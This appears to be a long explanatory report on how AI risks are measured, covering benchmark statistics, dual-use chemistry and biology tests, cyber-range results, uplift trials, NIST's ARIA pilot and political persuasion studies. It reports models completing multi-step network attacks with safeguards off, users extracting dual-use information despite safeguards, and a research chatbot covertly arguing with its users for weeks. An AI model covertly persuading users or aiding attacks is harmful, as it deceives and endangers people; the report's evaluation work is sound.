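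The Princeton University researchers tested 14 models with five runs per task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and the models' ability to predict their own failures, improved only slightly. The researchers used a limited set of benchmarks and call the findings preliminary, and newer models have since come out. The result is still a good reason to measure reliability directly rather than assume it rises with accuracy.

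Scoring is simple when a program can check the answer, for example by confirming that the model read a particular file on the control computer. Scoring a written attack plan is harder because a plan can be sound or unworkable in many ways. Testers increasingly have another language model score such answers against a list of criteria. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match and 17.1% used a language model as a judge.

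A judge's mistakes distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores. If a judge accepts 95% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, a weak model whose plans are good 20% of the time will score 27%, and a strong one whose plans are good 90% of the time will score 86.5%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the models from 70 points to 59.5, and adding questions to the test would not correct this. To find such errors, testers should have people grade a representative sample of the answers and compare those grades with the judge's.

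The answer key can be wrong too. The Princeton University researchers found errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A model that confidently solved a task could look overconfident because the key marked its answer wrong. When the researchers kept only tasks whose grading they had verified, the agents' measured ability to predict their own success improved in almost every case.

### How large is the error?

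Even a perfect judge leaves some uncertainty, because the testers used only a sample of the questions they could have asked. If each question counts as right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. It measures how far the score would typically move if the testers drew a new set of questions from the same pool. Take a model that scores 67% on 600 independent questions, the number of questions in DualChem and the best model's approximate score there:

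√(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which is about 3.8 points here, so it runs from roughly 63% to 71%. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate. Because of the square root, halving the interval takes four times as many questions, or 2,400. The formula is unsuitable for very high or low scores. For example, it gives a standard error of zero for a model that never fails on the test, even though its true rate is still uncertain.

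Careful elicitation can also widen the interval, because it leaves fewer questions for scoring. If the testers use three-quarters of their 600 questions to tune the prompt, they have 150 left for the final score. The standard error doubles to 3.8 points and the interval grows to 7.5 points either side, which accurately reflects the uncertainty in the score.

Related questions widen the interval because each adds less new information. Suppose the 600 questions come in 100 groups of six, and each group concerns one simulated network. A model that misunderstands a network will probably get several of its six questions wrong. In the extreme case it gets all six right or all six wrong every time, and the testers have in effect asked 100 questions. In general, when every group has m questions, testers should multiply the simple standard error by

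√(1 + (m − 1) × r),

where r is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for no connection to 1 for the extreme case. With six questions to a group and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error nearly doubles. This is a practical concern, since many benchmarks contain groups of this kind, such as the question families in *Humanity's First Exam*.

Repeated runs narrow the interval, but less than one might hope. They average out the randomness in the model's answers and do nothing about the choice of questions. Say that, of the total variance of 0.221 in the example (0.67 × 0.33), 0.150 comes from some questions being harder than others and 0.071 from the model answering differently from run to run. Five runs reduce only the second part:

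√((0.150 + 0.071 ÷ 5) ÷ 600) ≈ 0.017.

A tester who counted five runs of the same 600 questions as 3,000 independent questions would get a standard error of 0.9 points, about half the correct figure.

| Design, for a score of 67% | Standard error | 95% interval, either side |
|---|---|---|
| 600 independent questions, one run | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 600 independent questions, five runs | 1.7 points | 3.2 points |
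| 100 groups of six, correlation 0.5, one run | 3.6 points | 7.0 points |
| 100 groups of six, correlation 1, one run | 4.7 points | 9.2 points |

None of these figures accounts for leaked questions, weak elicitation or a poor judge. These errors bias the score, and a larger test makes the score more precise without removing the bias.

### Comparing two models

Officials often want to know whether a new model is better than the old one. Suppose model A scores 67% and model B scores 63%. If each had answered its own set of 600 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval for A's 4-point lead would run from about −1.4 to 9.4. Because that interval includes zero, the testers could not rule out that the models are equally good.

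They can do better by giving both models the same questions and looking at the results question by question.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 348 | 54 |
| A wrong | 30 | 168 |

The models agree on 516 questions, which say nothing about which of them is better. Only the 84 disagreements count. These make up 14% of the questions, and the standard error of the difference is

√((0.14 − 0.04²) ÷ 600) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 points.

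The interval now runs from about 1 to 7 points, so A has a real lead on questions of this kind. Using the same questions helps because a hard set lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels when the testers subtract one score from the other. The interval narrows more when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and it wouldn't narrow at all if their results were unrelated.

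Readers cannot do this calculation if a leaderboard shows only average scores, which is a good reason for testers to publish results for each question when security allows.

### This benchmark, or questions like it?

A score can measure two different things, and confusing them leads to the wrong margin of error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. NIST published the paper in February 2026 as AI 800-3, which, unlike AI 800-2, is a finished report.

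In the example with five runs, the interval for generalized accuracy was 3.2 points either side. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so only the randomness between runs matters:

√(0.071 ÷ (5 × 600)) ≈ 0.005.

That gives an interval of about one point. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence is too weak to tell which would do better on new questions. Assessing the risk of real attacks requires generalized accuracy, because the power company's network will not be in the test.

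Keller and colleagues also tried out a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing, the generalized linear mixed model. It estimates how able each AI system is and how difficult each question is at the same time. A simple version has the form

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

where p is the chance of a correct answer. A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Because every system's answers help to estimate the difficulty of the questions, the method can give narrower intervals than simple averages. It also makes more assumptions, and the intervals are only trustworthy if these roughly hold.

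They applied it to 22 leading models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, gives findings for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. A tester who used those labels to build an "easy" and a "hard" version of a test could end up with two versions of similar difficulty.

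The method also distinguishes variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks from another benchmark, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other asking whether arguments were logically valid. Results varied more from question to question in the table set, while the models more often gave different answers to the same question in the logic set. A tester with money for a larger study should therefore spend more of it on new questions for the table set and on repeated runs for the logic set.

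### Reporting the result

A good report on the power-company test would state the conditions the testers fixed at the start, such as the model's version and tools. It would also state which company ran the model, how long the model had, whether its safeguards were on, how the testers chose the prompt, how many runs they made, and who or what graded the results. It would give the interval and state whether it applies to the benchmark or to similar tasks. It should also mention any sign that the model recognised it was being tested.

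According to Smith, the AI 800-2 draft urges testers to qualify their claims and not extend them beyond what the benchmark covers. The testers could say that the model took control of the target in 67% of runs on simulated networks of twenty machines with nobody defending them, but not that it would succeed against two in three power companies.

The records behind a score can be as useful as the score itself. The Princeton University researchers read full transcripts of customer-service agents and found that the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the accuracy figures did not show. For a hacking test, the transcripts would show whether the model failed at the last step or never got past the first machine. An official would want to know which before deciding how soon to worry about the next version.

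## How do testers find out whether a model helps an attacker?

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, argues that testers should ask what risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. A high score on a hacking or chemistry test does not show how much more harm a criminal could do with the model. Testers need a threat model that describes the attacker and what limits them, and then have to find out whether the model would let that attacker work faster, on a larger scale or with less expertise.

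Testers have four main methods. Question sets are cheap and test a model's knowledge. In expert red teaming, specialists work with the model and judge how useful its help would be to an attacker. Simulated networks let a model attempt a whole cyberattack without endangering anyone. Randomised trials directly measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it, but they take months, and the models tested are often out of date before the results appear.

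### Question sets

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Developers use the scores to compare models. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a coding model from Meta answered 78.1% of the biology questions correctly, give or take 2.3 points, while three other models that anyone can download scored between 83.2% and 86.4%.

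This comparison supports the claim that Meta's model adds little to the knowledge attackers can already get from free models. It does not show that the free models are harmless. It also does not show what anyone could do with the knowledge, since a person planning an attack has no list of answers to choose from.

The questions in DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI, are closer to what a chemist might ask. FedScoop reports that the government chose the subject. Chemistry experts wrote the 600 questions, which cover tasks from designing molecules to purifying them. PhD-level reviewers checked the questions, and Scale kept them private. The average model scored about 50% and the best about 67%.

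*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) also reports that participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and about 48% with one. This is evidence of uplift, but only in answering questions and only among people with chemistry training. The announcement does not give the number of participants or a margin of error, or state whether people without a model could search the web. If they could not, a search engine might have provided some of the same gain. With a model's help, participants scored about the same as the average model did alone, so they may mostly have repeated the model's answers.

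The benchmark is more informative about safeguards. Answering a question that the model has recognised as dual-use isn't always a failure, because a graduate student may need the same answer for honest work. It is more worrying that refusals had little to do with danger. Sehwag told FedScoop that she would expect a model to refuse when the risk is high and the benefit low, but "we actually don't see this dependency". The models also agreed only weakly with the experts about how serious each question was.

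*CyberDualEval* (2026) reports a similar weakness in hacking, where models did not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. The benchmark has 430 tasks, each in three phases that run from analysing a software flaw to writing code that exploits it. Its main score measures how much work a model's response saves someone who wants to misuse the flaw. For some tasks, testers can run the model's code to check that it works, which they cannot do with a set of written questions.

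A model's test results in one field are a poor guide to its danger in another. In the discussion of the online essay *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, one writer notes that a pathogen can multiply and spread through a population, while the damage from most chemicals depends on how much an attacker makes and releases. A little help with a contagious disease could therefore matter more than a lot of help with a poison. An average score across chemical and biological questions would hide this difference.

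### Expert red teaming

Unlike a fixed list of questions, a virologist who plays the attacker can follow up on answers, notice a subtle mistake in the model's advice and try another approach when the model refuses. Red teaming is therefore good at finding dangers that nobody thought to put in a benchmark.

Testers can't easily measure uplift, the extra capability a model gives an attacker, by having a specialist such as a virologist question the model. A virologist knows what to ask and which answers to ignore, so a model that helps her may be useless to a beginner. Two specialists may also disagree about how dangerous the same answer is. Without a comparison group, testers don't know how far the same people would have got with a search engine instead.

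An early study at RAND, an American research organisation, dealt with the last of these problems by adding a comparison group. In the study, which Mouton, Lucas and Guest published in 2024, 36 people, some experts and some novices, planned imaginary biological attacks in small teams. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts then scored the plans. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

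For a time, this study was some of the best public evidence that models added little. It is now mainly of historical interest because the models dated from 2023. With so few teams, only a large effect would have stood out from chance. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the study could not show what the models would have contributed without safeguards. The teams only had to write a plan, so the study did not test whether anyone could carry it out.

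### Simulated networks

In cybersecurity, testers can let the model carry out the attack itself on a cyber range, a simulated network of computers with weaknesses for an attacker to find and combine. The model receives a goal and a set of tools, and has to plan, recover from mistakes and link many steps together. Testers can see clearly whether it reached the target, so they do not need an expert to judge how promising its plan looks.

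AISI has published results from three ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which makes it the closest to the power-company example.

| AISI's report | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | First model to finish |
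| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview was a later stage of the same model, and the AI Security Institute concluded that capability can jump without a new release. Results also depend on how much computing the testers use. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same extra progress, with no sign of levelling off, so a model may fail only because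 the testers stopped too early.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI limits how much text a model may process in tests of shorter tasks. By May, models would have succeeded too often without the limit for AISI to estimate reliably how long a task they could handle.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a test range that imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The builders planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one, and AISI expected it to remain difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run without human help. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about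 74%, which would still be alarming.

The attacks were also cheap. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

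The implications for a real company are less clear. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several other limits. The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search. A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI will test breaking in separately from moving around inside the network.

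The head start would matter little in the power-company example, because the hard part comes after the break-in. The lack of security staff matters more. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, measures evasion separately. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on individual network-attack tasks but only 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It also failed to break into any fully hardened target. These results make "can hack any company" a poor summary of what the model can do, though they don't contradict the Zero Energy result, because the two testers used different targets.

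Other evidence suggests these skills work outside simulations. The AI Security Institute reports that a frontier model found a way for an ordinary user of a real computing system to reach other users' work and data. The attack combined five steps, and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in model usage.

Tests without safeguards also give early warning about models that people can download and modify. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautioned that this does not predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, a company's filters will not block users from the abilities that the institute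 measured.

### Trials with people

In a randomised trial, testers choose at random who gets the model, so any other differences between the two groups should be due to chance. The comparison group needs whatever an attacker would have without the model, usually internet access.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks with a harmless virus, on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet. AI tools were blocked for 76 people, while the other 77 had the leading models of mid-2025 without the filters that normally catch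 dangerous questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to models more than doubling them.

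Active Site had expected far more people to finish, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the lower rates that occurred, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part.

People with models did better on some of the other outcomes. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of people without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. More people with models reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They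 turned to this analysis because few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had chosen in advance.

Novices gained much more in a trial done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to more than 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has difficult questions on practical virology, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. The comparison group could use the internet and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

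The trial's main result is that novices with models were "4.16 times more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. The whole interval is far above one, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models' safeguards were on, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

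The main public trial on hacking is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), a RAND study of less skilled attackers commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks. Half had models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest had no AI. Hardly anyone in either group finished the harder attacks. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience, but the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

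Safeguards slowed these participants down. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those refused had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured how much help people could get from models with safeguards in place, while Active Site came closer to measuring the models' full ability.

Both RAND and Active Site found signs that models help people start more than they help them finish. RAND's novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this early gain "onboarding" uplift. In the power-company calculation, a model that helps people start would increase the number of attempts per year even if it didn't change the chance of success at each step.

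### Do knowledge tests predict success in practice?

On the Virology Capabilities Test, models increased novices' scores more than fivefold. In Active Site's laboratory, people with models finished the core tasks no more often than people without them. Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from this contrast.

Critics of the knowledge tests point out that experts write the questions in technical language, and that novices often can't recognise a bad answer and ask for a better one, as an expert can. In Active Site's trial, models frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but their requests were correct about as often.

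Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to convey in text, such as keeping cells free of contamination and seeing whether they are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

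A model's own test score can overstate how much it helps a beginner, even on tasks that need no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models working alone often outscored novices who answered the same questions with the models' help.

The tests are not necessarily alarmist. Active Site's main result is consistent with models doubling the success rate, and its participants had only four hours of training in using them. Forty per cent of those with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have got them better advice. A determined attacker would probably practise more. But participants who used the models heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used them lightly, so practice might help less than expected.

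The study's conditions bias its estimate in both directions. Active Site provided equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and it simplified some of the tasks. But the participants used models from mid-2025, which make more mistakes than newer ones, and worked with them mainly through conversation. RAND warns that AI agents able to run specialised biological software could reduce the expertise now needed to use it. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

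Cybersecurity offers the best evidence that high scores can carry over into practice. By January 2026, nearly all the participants in RAND's trial had failed the harder attacks. In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones by itself. The tasks were different, so the results can't be compared directly, but they show that a trial measuring how well people use a model's help can miss the danger from a model that can carry out an attack alone. By the time RAND published its findings in May, the more important question about hacking was what a model could do on a criminal's instructions.

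Biology has not reached that point, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. For now, a high score on a biology or chemistry test is a good reason to run a more expensive test, but it is a poor estimate of how many people could cause harm. A low score is more reassuring if the testers worked hard to bring out the model's ability, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to guide a novice through the work. The published trials do not show how much the models of late 2026 would help. Finding out would take another laboratory trial with current models and several hundred people, including some with laboratory training, who may be able to make better use of the advice.

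## How can harm to society be measured?

Harm to society rarely has as clear an outcome as in Active Site's laboratory, where a participant either produced the virus or did not. Suppose a popular chatbot slightly favoured one side of a political question. Each user's opinion might move only a little over several months, and the news, friends and household bills would also influence it. Nobody could tell from one person's change of mind how much the chatbot had contributed.

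The harm also depends on how people use the system. A slanted chatbot will have little effect on the opinions of someone who only asks it for recipes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) distinguishes first-order effects, such as the accuracy or bias of a system's output, from second-order effects, such as changes in how people behave and work. Testers can measure many first-order effects in an afternoon by scoring the system's answers, but they have to study people, often for weeks, to measure second-order effects.

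A randomised trial needs a comparison group unaffected by the chatbot, which is hard to find once most people use chatbots or talk to friends who do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says these wider effects are hard to measure accurately.

### NIST's three levels of testing

In 2024 NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that puts the measurement part of its risk framework into practice. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. In model testing, an engineer sends a system fixed prompts to confirm what it can do. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they normally would, then answer questions about the experience. Field testing comes closest to measuring social harm, since NIST intends it to reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" a system has good or bad effects.

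*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. In its three tasks, an application had to discuss a TV series without giving away the plot (TV Spoilers), respect a user's diet (Meal Planner), or give correct travel information (Pathfinder). These tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. According to the red teamers' instructions, which NIST (2025) published with the results, spoilers represent private or dangerous information, and false travel facts represent confident errors in general. Ignored dietary needs represent risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.

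Annotators labelled 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. An application's overall score is its worst score across the three levels.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
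| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The applications did different tasks, so their scores cannot be used to rank them, but the scores do show how much the type of test matters. The travel planner looked almost free of risk on fixed prompts, but people found more wrong with it. The meal planner did worst on fixed prompts and best with ordinary users. The NIST paper *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests three possible reasons: users may have missed problems that the annotators spotted, the model may handle fixed prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. Model testing for the meal planner also used only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and the result determined the application's overall score.

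Users and annotators could also judge the same application differently. The typical field tester of the TV application reported no spoilers and rated its answers neutral for helpfulness and completeness, while annotators who read the field-test conversations recorded some broken rules. Both can be true because NIST also counts it as a violation when an application withholds information it should have given. In 741 uncalibrated judgements on whether an application had broken a rule, trained annotators answered yes 185 times and could not tell 111 times.

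The pilot was too small to estimate how often harm occurs. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the pilot's public red-teaming exercise, which was open to any adult US resident. But the scores were based on the opinions of only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The field testing advocated in *Reality Check* (2025) would involve thousands of testers. The scores also have no margins of error, which is another reason Greenberg and colleagues warn against using them to rank models.

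The pilot gives good reason to run more than one kind of test, but it did not measure harm to society. It came closest by asking field testers how likely they were to cook the meal, take the trip or watch the programme. The scores do not show that an application that keeps a plot secret would also keep medical records secret.

NIST has since turned to helping organisations run such tests themselves and published a planning manual for them in September 2026. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA does not certify products. Later versions are meant to let an agency or industry adjust the scores to the risks it is willing to accept.

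### Persuasion in the laboratory and in daily life

Two large 2026 studies of political persuasion seem to contradict each other. One found that AI is better than expert humans at changing people's minds, and the other found that a chatbot that secretly argued with its users for eight weeks hardly changed their views.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, asked people to rate their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. Participants then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI model or a human who tried to change their mind, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about something neutral instead. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours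 preparing and could win up to £1,000.

The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also moved opinion by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser.

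AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it provides. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

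These results agree with other survey experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on more than 19,000 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, most such studies make participants see the argument, so they cannot show how often people would encounter it on their own.

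For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

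| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Time of measurement | End of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |

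The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the argument. After five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. Even then, 40% of the group never had a conversation in which basic income came up.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message and then accept it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured acceptance among people who were certain to receive the message. The covert trial measured both steps together. Its figures also show how much each step contributed to the gap. The covert instruction raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on each person it reached was about

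0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The tenfold gap therefore combines a factor of about two from reaching fewer people and a factor of about five from persuading those reached less effectively. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. The effect of the open conversation had no time to fade before the survey, while some people in the covert group had met the argument weeks earlier. In the British experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Among people in the American trial whose conversations gave an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, the effect on those reached was about 0.14 standard deviations,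 twice the overall figure. Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison does not prove causation, because it depends on what people chose to talk about after the trial began.

The covert trial may understate what a determined company or government could do. The researchers told the chatbot to be restrained, and they changed only its instructions, although further training can make a model more persuasive. But they also made persuasion easier by choosing a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions and by paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. They expect the effect would be even smaller on a more divisive subject.

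Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it, although they did not use it measurably less during the trial. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably change more minds per conversation, but it would also be more likely to get caught.

An official worried about a rival state's chatbot should give more weight to the covert trial, because that state would want to hide its influence. The British experiments are a better guide to campaigns or fraudsters who can draw people into a long conversation. Neither result justifies ignoring the risk, since a one-point shift could decide a close election. Measuring such a shift reliably is expensive. A study with the covert trial's design and yes-or-no question would need about 37,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point effect,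 compared with the 2,566 who answered that trial's final survey.

Looking for attempts at covert persuasion by a chatbot takes far fewer resources than measuring their effect. Such attempts have to appear in what the chatbot writes, so Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders send it the same questions repeatedly and watch for answers that become more political. This audit could give warning before many people had changed their minds, though it would not show how many had.

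### Unequal errors

An average can hide harm that falls mainly on one group. Suppose the city that wants to summarise emergency calls tests its model on 1,000 recordings, and the model gets 20 addresses wrong. The overall error rate is 2%. But if 200 of the calls were in Spanish and 12 of the errors were in those calls, the rate is 6% for calls in Spanish and 1% for the rest.

The city would need more data before relying on the 6%. With only 200 calls, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 9%, and it would be wider for Spanish speakers over 70 or for a language with 20 recordings. Testers should therefore collect extra recordings from small groups instead of taking calls as they come. To check for unfairness, they also have to know each caller's group, which can mean collecting sensitive information.

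Testers have to choose which errors to compare between groups. A model that flags urgent calls can miss real emergencies or raise false alarms, and one group may have a higher rate of missed emergencies while another has a higher rate of false alarms. If emergencies are more common among one group's calls, an imperfect model generally can't give both groups the same rate of missed emergencies, the same rate of false alarms and flags that are equally likely to be correct. Benchmark results don't settle which inequality does the most harm, so the city has to decide.

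ARIA's Meal Planner is a weak substitute for a test of harmful bias. A recipe that ignores a nut allergy shows that the application failed one user, but such bias means that it fails some groups more often than others. Kennedy and colleagues describe a more direct approach, a red-teaming exercise that Singapore's media and technology authority ran with the non-profit Humane Intelligence in late 2024. Participants looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries. People who know a culture can recognise an insult or a stereotype that a translated question set would miss. This kind of red teaming finds examples of bias, but testers would still need matched prompts in each language to estimate how often it occurs.

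A system can affect groups differently even when its error rates are the same for each. In the British persuasion experiments, AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means relying on it for comfort or company so heavily that a person struggles to stop or withdraws from other people. Hours of use are a poor measure of it, because someone may spend all day using a chatbot to write software. Surveys that link heavy use to loneliness leave unclear whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people turn to chatbots.

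A trial could establish the direction of cause by giving some people a warm, talkative chatbot and others a plainer one, then following both groups for months. Researchers could ask participants about friendships and distress, and observe what happens when access stops for a week. The covert persuasion trial shows that much of this design is feasible, as its researchers used their own chatbot and weekly surveys. During its first four weeks, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. This result measures trust rather than dependence, and the cause of the rise is unclear because those weeks had no comparison group.

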